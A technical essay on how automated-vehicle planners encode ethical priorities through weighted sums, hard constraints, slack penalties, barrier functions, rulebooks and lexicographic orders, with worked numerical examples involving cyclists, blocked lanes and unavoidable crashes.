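Even with carefully chosen exchange rates, a weighted sum tends to jump between extremes. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) compares four trajectories for a car behind a cyclist and scores them by the reasons of a policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. With equal weights, overtaking through a small gap ranked first and following cautiously ranked last. Minor changes to the weights put a different trajectory first.

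In the cyclist scene with the 1.5 m minimum, each metre of shortfall saves 4 units of delay cost. If the planner gives each metre of shortfall a weight W, its total cost changes by W − 4 per metre. It therefore chooses the full metre of shortfall at W = 3.9 and none at W = 4.1. No weight gives half a metre a lower total cost than both extremes. A designer who wants a compromise will find that a small change in the weight switches the car from one kind of driving to another.

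Sometimes a compromise is out of reach altogether. Suppose a branch has fallen into the lane. The car can swerve right, towards a cyclist, or left, towards an oncoming truck. It can also brake hard, which puts the passenger and the cyclist at moderate risk from the traffic behind. The risks, again invented, are:

| Option | Passenger | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve right | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| Swerve left | 0.030 | 0.002 |
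| Brake | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Braking is a reasonable choice. Neither swerve is better than braking for both people, and braking has by far the lowest maximum risk. Let v be the weight on the passenger's risk and 1 − v the weight on the cyclist's. Braking then costs 0.018 whatever v is, while swerving right costs 0.030 − 0.028v and swerving left costs 0.002 + 0.028v. The two swerves' costs always average 0.016, so at least one swerve costs less than braking and the planner never brakes, whatever the value of v.

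Each option is a point on a graph with the passenger's risk on one axis and the cyclist's on the other. Minimizing a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight line across the graph towards lower risk and selecting the last point it touches. This method can reach every efficient compromise if the set of achievable points is *convex*, which means that the straight line between any two of them stays within the set. Here the set has a gap between the two swerves, and braking lies on the higher-risk side of the line that joins them, so no choice of weights selects it. Obstacles in the road often create such gaps.

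A defender of weighted sums could suggest tossing a coin to choose between the swerves. Each person would then face a risk of 0.016 before the toss, which is lower than with braking, but one of them would face a risk of 0.030 after it. Whether the coin is fairer than braking depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances beforehand or the danger they end up in. Geisslinger rejected random choice for the Munich planner because the car would sometimes carry out a trajectory other than the apparent best. That objection has little force when two trajectories tie for first place, as the swerves do at equal weights. A planner that replans ten times a second would also have to store the result of the toss, or it might swerve one way and then the other.

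The equality term can also lead the planner to choose a balanced option, because it depends on the size of the difference between two risks and so makes the total cost nonlinear in those risks. With the Munich terms for total risk and equality, either swerve has a cost of 0.016 · w_B + 0.028 · w_E, and braking has a cost of 0.018 · w_B. The planner brakes once w_E exceeds about 0.07 times w_B. Levelling down, which makes someone worse off without benefiting anyone, starts only at 0.5 times w_B. In this example, the equality term therefore favours the balanced option without levelling down across a wide range of weights, including the survey's. This is the strongest argument for including the equality term, provided that someone checks the ratio of the weights.

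The same difficulty can return between the combined risk cost and the cost of delay, since the planner still adds those two with fixed weights. Engineers can avoid it by taking one quantity out of the sum. If they forbid every trajectory that gives the cyclist a risk above 0.020 and minimize the passenger's risk among the rest, the planner can no longer swerve right, and it chooses braking over swerving left because the passenger's risk is 0.018 rather than 0.030. The planner then no longer trades the cyclist's risk against the passenger's, but it needs a rule for cases where every available trajectory exceeds the 0.020 limit.

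## Hard constraints and what happens when they cannot all be met

The limit of 0.020 on the cyclist's risk is a hard constraint, and Gerdes and Thornton proposed using hard constraints for collisions in general.

### Collisions as rules, traffic law as a cost

Gerdes and Thornton matched two mathematical devices to two families of moral theory. Consequentialism judges an act by its results, much as an optimizer adds up costs and selects the lowest total. Deontological theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, concern which choices are "morally required, forbidden, or permitted". A constraint likewise forbids a set of trajectories, whatever their total cost. Gerdes and Thornton thought a car needed both, and they modelled its constraints on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics:

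1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1 or 2.

A designer could instead make the cost of a collision a million times that of a jerk of the steering wheel. Gerdes and Thornton objected that costs of such different sizes can make the optimization numerically unstable, so that the commands change rapidly or become extreme. A huge weight also obscures the priority, which is to avoid the collision however abrupt the steering has to be.

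The rules refer to collisions rather than injuries because software can recognize a cyclist far more easily than it can predict an injury. This also avoids a perverse result Goodall had described, in which a car that minimizes injury hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive. However, the car would cause heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a bruise. Gerdes and Thornton conceded that this could be worse for society overall, but thought people might accept it in return for a clear priority on human life, since unavoidable collisions should be very rare.

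They preferred to treat traffic law as a cost, because human drivers do. People roll through stop signs and drive slightly above the speed limit, and Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. Gerdes later argued, in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), that the existing social contract around driving should apply to automated vehicles too. In practice, though, automated vehicles often appear to prioritize strict adherence to traffic rules in everyday dilemmas, according to *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025).

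### The blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder on the right and an obstacle blocking its lane. They reused the cost function from their introductory example, the sum of path error and steering changes. The car could brake, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right over the shoulder.

With both lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car braked to a stop and could not continue. It had broken no rule, but together with the obstacle it formed a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. A very high cost for crossing the boundaries had the same effect.

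With soft boundaries, the car drove around the obstacle. In a passing zone, a low cost on crossing the centre line let it use the left lane, while the hard constraint against collisions ruled this out whenever traffic was coming. Where poor visibility could keep the car from detecting oncoming traffic in time, Gerdes and Thornton kept the centre-line constraint strong and let the car use the shoulder. The designer could allow the car onto the shoulder at normal speed, or only after it had stopped and found no other way forward.

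The Stanford group then developed the scheme further, and *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles* (Németh, 2023) briefly describes the resulting controller. Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, used model predictive control with deontological rules as constraints and utilitarian principles in the cost function. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reported experiments with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. The steering controller had to balance path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law, and the runs showed the effects of different design choices. Thornton drew on virtue ethics, which starts from good character, to help set the relative weights.

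*Agent-Based Ethical Decision-Making Control Optimization Framework for Self-driving Vehicles* (Yusha'u, 2022) simulates a similar scene using "tubes", each of which limits how far left or right the car may be at each time step. One tube led past the obstacle on the left, one led past it on the right, and one ended in a stop. The car took the left tube when crossing the divider counted as safe and the right tube when the shoulder looked safer. When both had the same weight, it braked to a stop.

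### When no trajectory meets every constraint

The car in the blocked lane still had a feasible planning problem, because stopping met every constraint. A problem becomes infeasible when every trajectory, including stopping, violates at least one constraint. Adding a constraint either shrinks the set of feasible trajectories or leaves it unchanged, so the more constraints a designer adds, the more likely it is that in some situation no trajectory will meet them all.

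Suppose a car 2 m wide is driving in a lane 3.5 m wide, with a double line on its left. A cyclist occupies the rightmost metre of the lane. Let y be the distance from the right edge of the lane to the right side of the car. To pass, the car has to meet two conditions:

Leave the cyclist 1.5 m: y ≥ 2.5

Stay right of the double line: y + 2 ≤ 3.5, so y ≤ 1.5

No value of y satisfies both constraints, but the problem remains feasible as long as the car can wait behind the cyclist. If the cyclist has just pulled out of a side street, too close for the car to slow down in time, no trajectory satisfies the constraints.

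When the constraints cannot all be met, a solver typically returns an "infeasible" status code and no usable plan. Any numbers it returns come from its last attempt and may violate the constraints by any amount. A solver that improves a plan gradually may report failure even when a valid plan exists that uses a different kind of motion. The car still needs a command within a fraction of a second, so engineers have to decide in advance what it will do when the solver fails.

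The usual remedy is to add a *slack variable* s to each constraint that may give way. The slack is the amount of violation, and the planner pays a penalty for it:

minimize J + ρ₁ · s₁² + ρ₂ · s₂²

subject to y ≥ 2.5 − s₁, y ≤ 1.5 + s₂, s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 0

This problem always has a solution, because the slacks can grow until some trajectory satisfies the relaxed constraints. The two limits are 1 m apart, so s₁ and s₂ must add up to at least 1. If ρ₁ is 9, ρ₂ is 1 and the other costs are negligible, the total penalty is lowest at s₁ = 0.1 and s₂ = 0.9. The car then crosses the double line by 0.9 m and leaves the cyclist 1.4 m. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car could have crossed by the full metre and left the cyclist 1.5 m. This is a priority reversal, even though the designer wrote the cyclist's space as a constraint. The extent of the reversal depends on the size and shape of the penalties.

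Gerdes and Thornton used slack variables to rank their three rules, with a higher weight on hitting a pedestrian than on hitting a car. They described the result as a hybrid that is deontological until a dilemma arises and consequentialist within it. The ranking, which consists of weights, only matters when the car cannot follow all three rules. Large differences between those weights can bring back the numerical problems that constraints were meant to avoid.

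### Barrier functions and safety filters

Model predictive control checks constraints along a planned trajectory. A *control barrier function* restricts the command the car may carry out right now, by limiting how quickly the car can approach the edge of a safe set. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Every command u must then satisfy

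ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, h after t seconds is at least h(0) · e^(−αt), which never drops below zero. A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

A *safety filter* applies this inequality to the output of another controller, which may be a learned policy. It finds the permitted command closest to the proposed one:

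minimize (u − u_proposed)² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

For many vehicle models, the inequality is linear in u, and a computer can solve the problem quickly. If the proposed command already satisfies the inequality, the filter does not change the command.

Take a car at speed v approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d, with maximum braking b. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a suitable function is the distance left over:

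h = d − v² / (2b)

Working out ḣ for an acceleration a turns the inequality into a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ b · (α · h / v − 1)

With v = 12 m/s, b = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the stopping distance is 12 m. At a distance of 30 m, the car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 20 m, it must brake at at least 2 m/s², and at 12 m it must brake fully.

The guarantee first requires an h for which, in every state in the safe set, some command within the car's physical limits satisfies the inequality. The function above meets this condition because, at the edge of the safe set, the inequality requires exactly the car's full braking. The simpler choice h = d does not, because its safe set includes states in which the car is moving and too close to the obstacle to stop in time.

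The model also must be accurate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 18 m to stop. At 15 m, the formula still gives a margin of 3 m, although braking can no longer prevent the collision. The obstacle must also stay still, the filter must update often enough that h cannot fall below zero between commands, and the measured distance must be accurate.

Two barrier constraints can conflict even if each can be satisfied alone. Suppose one requires braking of at least 4 m/s² to protect a cyclist ahead, and another allows no more than 3 m/s² because a truck is following closely. No command satisfies both, so the filter's optimization problem is infeasible. The designer can add slack variables, which need weights, or decide which constraint takes priority.

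### Giving up constraints in the right order

*Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (Pavlasek, Li and colleagues, 2023) formally defines which constraints a controller may violate when it cannot meet them all. The designer ranks constraints on the final state by importance, which gives a series of nested sets. The smallest set contains the final states that meet every constraint. Each larger set drops the least important remaining constraint, until only the most important one is left. A sequence of commands is *blameworthy* if it ends outside the smallest set that the system could have reached, and *blameless* otherwise. A *blamelessly optimal* sequence has the lowest mission cost, such as fuel use, among the blameless ones.

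They proved that for some mission costs, minimizing a single continuous formula cannot produce a sequence that is both blameless and optimal. A continuous formula that enforces the order must have the same value everywhere on the edge of each set and no higher value inside. It therefore cannot favour one point on the edge over the rest, even if the mission cost is lowest there. Their algorithm instead solves two problems, first finding the smallest reachable set and then minimizing the mission cost within it. Trying the sets one after another gives the same answer but may require as many optimizations as there are constraints.

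The group tested the algorithm on a simulated rocket with 12 seconds of power. The rocket started 100 m up and 130 m to one side of its target, drifting away at 10 m/s. It could not reach the smallest of five landing sets, which required landing within 5 m of the target at a horizontal speed of at most 0.5 m/s. Both the two-stage algorithm and the one-by-one search landed it in the third set, which allowed up to 7 m/s and roughly 30 m from the target. A weighted controller that aimed for the centre of the smallest set landed too fast for any of the five sets when the weight on the target was high, and reached only the fourth when it was low.

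The definition of blamelessness has two weaknesses that matter for cars. First, it counts each constraint as either met or broken, so if a car cannot leave 1.5 m of room, leaving 1.4 m counts the same as leaving 0.2 m. The designer can fix this by adding sets for 1.4 m, 1.3 m and so on. Second, the definition leaves out every constraint below the first one that fails, even those the system could still meet.

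A third gap is that the algorithm takes the starting state as given, so a car that arrived much too fast can count as blameless from then on. The European expert group applied a stricter test to dilemmas that also covers whether reasonable earlier action would have prevented them.

*Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (Prignoli, Quan and colleagues, 2025) addresses ordered relaxation of constraints in autonomous driving. It builds on *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), whose framework aims to satisfy its constraints at all times. The guarantee rests on *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the problem is feasible now, it will also be feasible at the next step. If the current plan ends in a safe set, the car can carry out the first step, keep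 the rest of the plan and add one more safe command at the end. The new plan is valid provided that the constraints on the remaining steps have not tightened.

The constraints become tighter when another driver cuts in closer than the planner predicted. Prignoli and colleagues then relax them through a fixed sequence of modes. The first mode permits a shorter following distance, and the second also permits braking beyond the comfort limit. The third, for an emergency lane change, relaxes the comfort limits on sideways acceleration and its rate of change, and drops the requirement to stay behind the other vehicle. In each mode, the method first finds the smallest relaxation that makes the problem feasible, then minimizes the ordinary cost. The planner therefore can't relax a limit further to save time, as it can when a slack penalty is too low.

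The method was tested in two simulated highway scenes based on recorded traffic. In one, a vehicle cut across from the left. A shorter following distance was not enough, so the controlled car braked beyond the comfort limit, then returned to gentle driving as it restored the gap. In the other, neither of the first two modes was feasible, so the car moved into the left lane.

The order in which the constraints are relaxed is open to question. The car gives up following distance before gentle braking, although that distance allows for reaction time and safe braking. Prignoli and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary abrupt braking, and they kept the constraint against collision hard throughout. The order still puts a passenger's comfort ahead of part of a safety margin, and a designer with the opposite priority would relax the braking limit first.

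The guarantee has also become narrower. Exact relaxations take too long to compute, so one neural network estimates them and another predicts which modes are feasible. The proof assumes that the first network's error stays within a known bound. If another road user's movement differs too much from what was predicted, the algorithm reports failure and exits, and another part of the car has to take over.

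### What the constraint leaves out

As long as the problem is feasible and the model is correct, a hard constraint has an advantage over a weighted sum, because the controller will not violate it, however much time that would save. This protection covers only the condition as written.

In Németh's simulations, a child frightened by a dog runs into the road in front of an automated car while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The planner forbids the car to leave the road, even for an empty pavement, and forbids its centre to enter a zone around each person or vehicle. The cost function rewards following the reference path, driving close to the speed limit and steering gently. In the first scenario, the car swerves left and drives between the child and the oncoming car. When Németh raises the speed limit from 40 km/h to 60 and then 80 km/h, the car still drives through the gap, braking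 harder at the highest speed, and Németh judges the manoeuvre safe.

A careful human driver would probably not aim for that gap at such a speed. The planner aims for it because a trajectory just outside the child's zone satisfies the constraint as well as one that passes 2 m away, and nothing in the cost function rewards extra distance or a lower speed near a child. The simulation also uses perfect detection and does not model how the child might react. Adding a cost for passing close to people would help, but the planner would then trade the extra distance against time.

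A poorly worded constraint can also cause harm. In Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a car that follows Asimov's first law literally might refuse to brake before a crash, because braking would give its passengers whiplash first. Gerdes and Thornton's wording avoids this because braking isn't a collision. But their rules allow the car to pass a cyclist so closely that the cyclist falls over without being touched. Rule 1 would also have the car hit a truck head-on rather than brush a cyclist at walking pace, although that crash could kill several people.

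A constraint may also contain a number chosen for reasons other than ethics. Pickering, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Variable trust control setting for autonomous vehicle highway navigation*, base virtual boundaries between vehicles on deontological ethics, but offer them as part of a setting that helps users "feel in control". The car may strictly keep to such a boundary even if the distance has little moral basis. Human override also limits the rules, since every autonomous vehicle that Gerdes and Thornton knew of had an emergency switch that returned control to the driver, who could then break any rule.

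### When stopping is itself a danger

Many designs fall back on stopping when no trajectory meets every constraint, and German law requires a vehicle to enter a minimal-risk state if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. In Németh's third scenario, both the child and an older pedestrian are on the road and the planner finds no way past them. The car brakes as hard as it can, keeps its steering straight and stops in time, though Németh notes that it might have hit them if they had been closer.

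The objection is that stopping moves the danger to other people. Hard braking on a wet road, or with another vehicle close behind, can cause a crash that steering would have avoided. Other drivers may also pull into oncoming traffic to get around a stationary car. None of this breaks Gerdes and Thornton's rules, which cover only the car's own collisions. They acknowledged that a car could avoid one crash but make another unavoidable for other vehicles, and suggested that communication between vehicles and suitable constraints could prevent this.

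Németh's main defence of stopping is that it is predictable. People in front of a car that brakes in a straight line can work out where it will go and may have time to get away, whereas a swerving car can surprise them. This is a good argument for the last second before an impact with a pedestrian. It is weaker on a fast road, where the driver behind may not expect a stop, and it hardly applies to a car that has been standing in a blocked lane for ten minutes.

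Gerdes and Thornton's own design handles the blocked lane better. The car stops, giving its sensors time to check the shoulder and the oncoming lane, then slowly crosses a line if the way is clear. This keeps collision avoidance as a hard constraint and relaxes only traffic law. It would not satisfy the German requirement to stay in a minimal-risk state if crossing the line is illegal.

A designer could also add a constraint to protect following traffic, such as forbidding the car to stop just beyond a bend. The car would then have to choose a safer stopping place while one was still within reach. But if an obstacle is already blocking the road beyond the bend, the new constraint rules out the only trajectory that avoids a collision, and the planner again has to decide which rule to break.

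## Strict priority orders and rulebooks

The methods that drop constraints in order of priority apply only when a planning problem is infeasible. A full priority order also covers delay and comfort, and it applies to every plan the car makes, even on an empty road.

### The cascade

Mathematicians call a strict order *lexicographic* because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Give each trajectory x a list of violations c₁(x), c₂(x), …, c_N(x), with the most important first. In the standard definition, which Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, also use, x ranks ahead of y if

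cᵢ(x) < cᵢ(y) at the first position i where the two lists differ

The first position where two trajectories' lists differ decides which ranks higher, and later positions don't matter. Two trajectories tie only if their lists are identical. The definition contains no weights, so it sets no exchange rate between positions.

The usual way to find the best trajectory is a cascade, which solves one optimization problem per tier:

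1. Minimize c₁ over all trajectories, and call the result c₁*.
2. Minimize c₂ over the trajectories with c₁ = c₁*, and call the result c₂*.
3. Minimize c₃ over the trajectories with c₁ = c₁* and c₂ = c₂*, and so on down the list.

The last problem usually minimizes an ordinary performance cost, such as delay or jerky steering.

In the cyclist scene, the shortfall from 1.5 m is the top tier and delay is below it. The car can wait behind the cyclist, so the smallest possible shortfall is zero, and the cascade picks the quickest trajectory that leaves the full 1.5 m. Passing half a metre from the cyclist would save 4 units of delay cost, but the cascade would reject that trajectory even if it saved 400. A weighted sum with a weight of 4.1 on the shortfall gives the same result only until heavier traffic pushes the saving above 4.1 units per metre. If parked cars and late detection of the cyclist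 make a shortfall of 0.3 m unavoidable, the cascade fixes the shortfall at 0.3 m and then minimizes delay.

Halder and colleagues illustrate a three-tier order with a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third:

| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
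| Overtakes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in its lane | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The top tier rules out the trajectory that collides, the progress tier rules out the one that stays in lane, and the lane tier selects the one that overtakes and then returns to the lane. If the two lower tiers were swapped, the car would stay in its lane behind the broken-down vehicle.

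A cascade needs one optimization per tier, and each has more constraints than the last. Halder and colleagues found this impractical for their cost functions, which take a lot of computation and have many discontinuities, so they combined the tiers into a single number. This is possible only under certain conditions.

### Rules, scores and gaps in the ranking

A self-driving car has to follow far more than three rules, and people may not know how to rank some of them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a more flexible scheme for the cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the vehicle supplier Aptiv. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that gives every outcome a violation score of zero or more, where an outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road.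 The scheme has no concept of infeasibility, because the car has to pick the least bad outcome even when every outcome is terrible.

The score should therefore reflect how badly the car breaks the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 whenever the car exceeds 45 km/h, a car that has to exceed the limit once can't improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes. Graded scores avoid the all-or-nothing judgement in Pavlasek and colleagues' definition of blamelessness.

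The rules are ranked by a *preorder*, so one rule may rank above another, the two may share a rank, or they may be unranked relative to each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When every rule ranks strictly above or below every other rule, this comparison gives the lexicographic order.

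Censi and colleagues use four trajectories near an obstacle to show what happens when a rulebook leaves two rules unranked against each other. Trajectory *a* ends blocked behind the obstacle. Trajectory *b* stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Trajectories *c* and *d* leave enough room but cross the lane boundary, and *d* is longer than *c*. Not being blocked ranks highest and a short path lowest, with clearance and lane keeping in between, unranked against each other. So *b*, *c* and *d* all beat *a*, and *c* beats *d*. But *b* has no ranking against *c* or *d*, because all three avoid being blocked and *b* is worse than the other two on clearance but better on lane keeping.

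Censi and colleagues deliberately leave some rules unranked because they want a shared rulebook to fix only what matters and leave the rest to each manufacturer. However, a planner can't treat two unranked trajectories as equal. If it treated *b* as equal to both *c* and *d*, it would have to treat *c* and *d* as equal, although *c* is better. Developers therefore have to add the missing rankings before the car can choose. Ranking clearance above lane keeping makes *c* the best trajectory, and the opposite ranking makes *b* the best.

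Censi and colleagues proved that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference a rulebook already contains:

- *Priority refinement* adds a ranking between two rules that had none.
- *Aggregation* merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding their scores with positive weights.
- *Augmentation* adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Inserting a rule above existing ones can reverse earlier preferences. Suppose a car prefers the quicker of two trajectories that leave a cyclist the same room. A new rule against driving through puddles, ranked above delay, may make the car choose the slower one. This complicates Censi and colleagues' plan for an international rulebook to which each country adds its own rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. Augmentation adds new rules below existing ones, so if the international rulebook already contains passenger comfort,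 comfort would outrank driving on the correct side of the road. The international rulebook can therefore contain only rules that should outrank every later addition.

Aggregating rules within a tier also reintroduces weights. NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 in roughly a dozen ranked groups, an average of about 17 rules per group. In one of their experiments, a rule against changing lanes close to a junction shared a tier with a rule against sharp turning, and their relative weight determined where the car changed lanes.

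Another experiment shows that changing the priority order can change what a car does in an unavoidable crash. The planner of a research car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly received two vehicles as input, one in each lane about 12 m ahead, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. Braking was limited to 3.5 m/s², so the car could not avoid a collision. When every collision counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down before the impact. A second order put liability before the severity of the crash, giving priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault over those caused by others. The planner followed this order perfectly by staying in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

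### From rulebooks to control

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, turned rulebooks into a controller for a realistic vehicle model. They ranked every rule against every other, allowing ties, and rules of equal rank form a tier. The controller enforces the rules with control barrier functions and first tries to satisfy them all. If that is infeasible, it relaxes the lowest tier, then the second-lowest alone, then both together, and continues upwards in this way until it finds a solution. With N tiers, there are 2^N combinations to try in the worst case.

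Unlike a pure cascade, this procedure adds slack penalties for all the relaxed rules to one cost, with larger penalties for higher tiers. The other rules remain hard constraints, but the controller can trade violations of the relaxed rules against each other and against control effort. A slack penalty that is too small can therefore reverse the priority order, as it did with the cyclist and the double line.

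The simulations used eight rules, including clearance from pedestrians and vehicles, lane keeping and a minimum speed. In one scene, a parked car partly blocked the lane, a pedestrian had just got out of the car, and another vehicle was driving in the next lane. No trajectory met every rule, so the controller relaxed the lowest-ranked one, minimum speed. The car stopped behind the parked vehicle and kept all the other rules. This was correct under the chosen order, but Xiao and colleagues called it undesirable. To get the car moving, they also relaxed lane keeping, contrary to their own ranking, and proposed a new rule about reaching the destination that would rank above lane keeping.

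The car gets stuck, as in Gerdes and Thornton's blocked lane example, but here the cause is that the lane boundary ranks above progress. Strict priorities remove the need to tune weights between tiers, but someone still has to check, for every pair of tiers, what happens when the higher one overrides the lower one completely.

Other planners rank the things a car might hit. In *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rasekhipour (2017) developed a model predictive controller that prioritizes obstacles, tested it in simulation with a detailed vehicle model, and ran it in real time on an autonomous test vehicle. Wang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to ethics with a lexicographic framework that, according to *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), ranks road users by priority and reduces collision risk for each in turn, starting with the highest-ranked.

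A strict order among people is harder to defend than one that puts people above property. Suppose pedestrians rank above cyclists, and a car can lower a pedestrian's risk from 0.010 to 0.009 by raising a cyclist's from 0.010 to 0.500. A lexicographic planner takes that option, but it would not if the two shared a tier and it minimized the sum of their risks. The ranking could still suit cases where one road user is much more easily injured, but a harm model like the Munich planner's can represent that difference without giving either person absolute priority.

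### Six levels in ten milliseconds

Xiao and colleagues' online controller took about 0.9 seconds per step on a desktop computer, too slow for a car that replans ten times a second. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025) presents a much faster method for constraints that are linear in the planner's unknowns.

They defined the *prioritized intersection* of two sets of permitted plans as the plans in the more important set that violate the other set the least. If the sets overlap, this is their ordinary intersection. If they don't, it still contains at least one plan, provided that the more important set does. In the scene with the double line, the car needed y ≥ 2.5 to leave the cyclist 1.5 m and y ≤ 1.5 to stay out of the oncoming lane. If the cyclist's room comes first, the prioritized intersection is y = 2.5, and the car crosses the line by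 a metre. If the line comes first, it is y = 1.5, and the cyclist gets half a metre. The slack penalties of 9 and 1 instead gave a compromise at y = 2.4.

For more than two levels, the method applies the same operation repeatedly. At each level i it finds the smallest loosening εᵢ that makes the constraints compatible with everything above:

minimize ‖Λᵢεᵢ‖² subject to gᵢ(z) ≤ εᵢ and gⱼ(z) ≤ εⱼ* for every higher level j

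Here z is the plan, gᵢ(z) ≤ 0 are the original constraints of level i, and εⱼ* are the loosenings already fixed. Λᵢ contains the relative weights of constraints on the same level. The controller then minimizes its ordinary cost over the plans that remain. The solver is fast partly because it starts each level with the constraints that were binding at the level above. On random problems with ten levels, it beat two existing solvers, with the widest margin when most of the constraints were inequalities, as they are in driving.

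The driving test simulated a car that moved at constant speed and could only steer. The six priority levels were the steering limit, the grip of the tyres, staying on the road and three obstacles of differing importance. The controller resolved all the conflicts and computed each command within its 10-millisecond time step. Changing the priority order of the obstacles changed which ones the car avoided.

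This makes strict priorities practical in real time, at least for a simple problem. The plan covered only 30 steps, or 0.3 seconds, whereas a road vehicle needs to plan several seconds ahead, and the obstacles were given as ready-made limits on the car's sideways position. Arnström and Garofalo's introduction puts avoiding collisions above staying on the road, but their experiment reverses this order. The simulated car would therefore hit an obstacle rather than leave the road, which may be right if the obstacle is a cardboard box but hardly if it is a pedestrian.

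### When a millimetre outweighs a minute

Under a strict order, even the smallest gain on a high tier outweighs any loss on the tiers below it. Halder and colleagues compare the cost lists (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first ranks higher because its top-tier cost is 0.001 lower, even though its second cost is 98 higher. In the cyclist scene, if some shortfall is unavoidable, the planner would add a minute of delay to reduce it from 301 mm to 300 mm.

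In practice, a strict priority order can leave the lower tiers with no effect. Xiao and colleagues note that two continuous scores are very unlikely to be equal. If the top tier rewarded distance from the cyclist, one trajectory would nearly always be best by a tiny amount, and delay would almost never affect the choice. The threshold of 1.5 m prevents this because all trajectories that leave at least that much room tie with a shortfall of zero. Lower priorities therefore have the most influence when the car can fully satisfy the higher ones, and the least in an emergency, when the top tier may leave only one trajectory.

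The same sensitivity affects testing. Xiao and colleagues also used their method to judge recorded or hand-drawn trajectories, and failed any trajectory if the controller could find a better one. One trajectory had a violation score of 0.682 on minimum speed and failed because a score of 0.539 was possible. It would also have failed if the best possible score had been 0.681. Xiao and colleagues expected this test to fail too many trajectories, and suggested adding a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

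### The tolerance circle

The obvious remedy is to ignore small differences on the higher tier. Suppose the planner treats two shortfalls as equal if they differ by no more than 5 cm, and then chooses the shorter delay. It has three options:

| Option | Shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 30 s |
| B | 4 cm | 20 s |
| C | 8 cm | 10 s |

B beats A, because their shortfalls differ by only 4 cm and B is quicker. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their shortfalls differ by 8 cm, which exceeds the tolerance, and A leaves more room. Each option loses to another, so there is no best one.

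A planner that compares candidates one at a time will still return an answer, but the answer depends on the order they arrive in. It ends with C if the order is A, B, C, with B if the order is C, A, B, and with A if the order is B, C, A. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of rule in 1969 and found that some people's choices between gambles form such cycles.

A cascade can avoid the circle by measuring the tolerance from the best available value. With all three options, the smallest shortfall is zero, so the planner keeps A and B and chooses B. If an oncoming car rules out A, the smallest shortfall becomes B's 4 cm, which brings C within the tolerance, and the planner chooses C. It then passes 4 cm closer to the cyclist because it lost an option it would not have used.

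Fixed bins avoid both problems. If every shortfall from 0 to 5 cm goes in one bin and every shortfall above 5 and up to 10 cm in the next, A and B tie, C is worse, and the planner chooses B with or without A. Because the bins are ordered, the planner's preferences can't form a circle. The drawback is that the planner will accept any delay to reduce a shortfall from 5.1 to 4.9 cm, even though it ignores the much larger difference between 5.1 and 9.9 cm.

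Halder and colleagues use bins of this kind but reserve the lowest for exactly zero violation, so a plan with a shortfall of 1 mm still ranks below one with none. Their highest bin has no upper limit. In their example with the broken-down vehicle, the collision tier has only two bins, for no collision and any collision. Once a crash is unavoidable, that tier does not favor a milder one. A designer who notices this can fix it by adding bins for severity.

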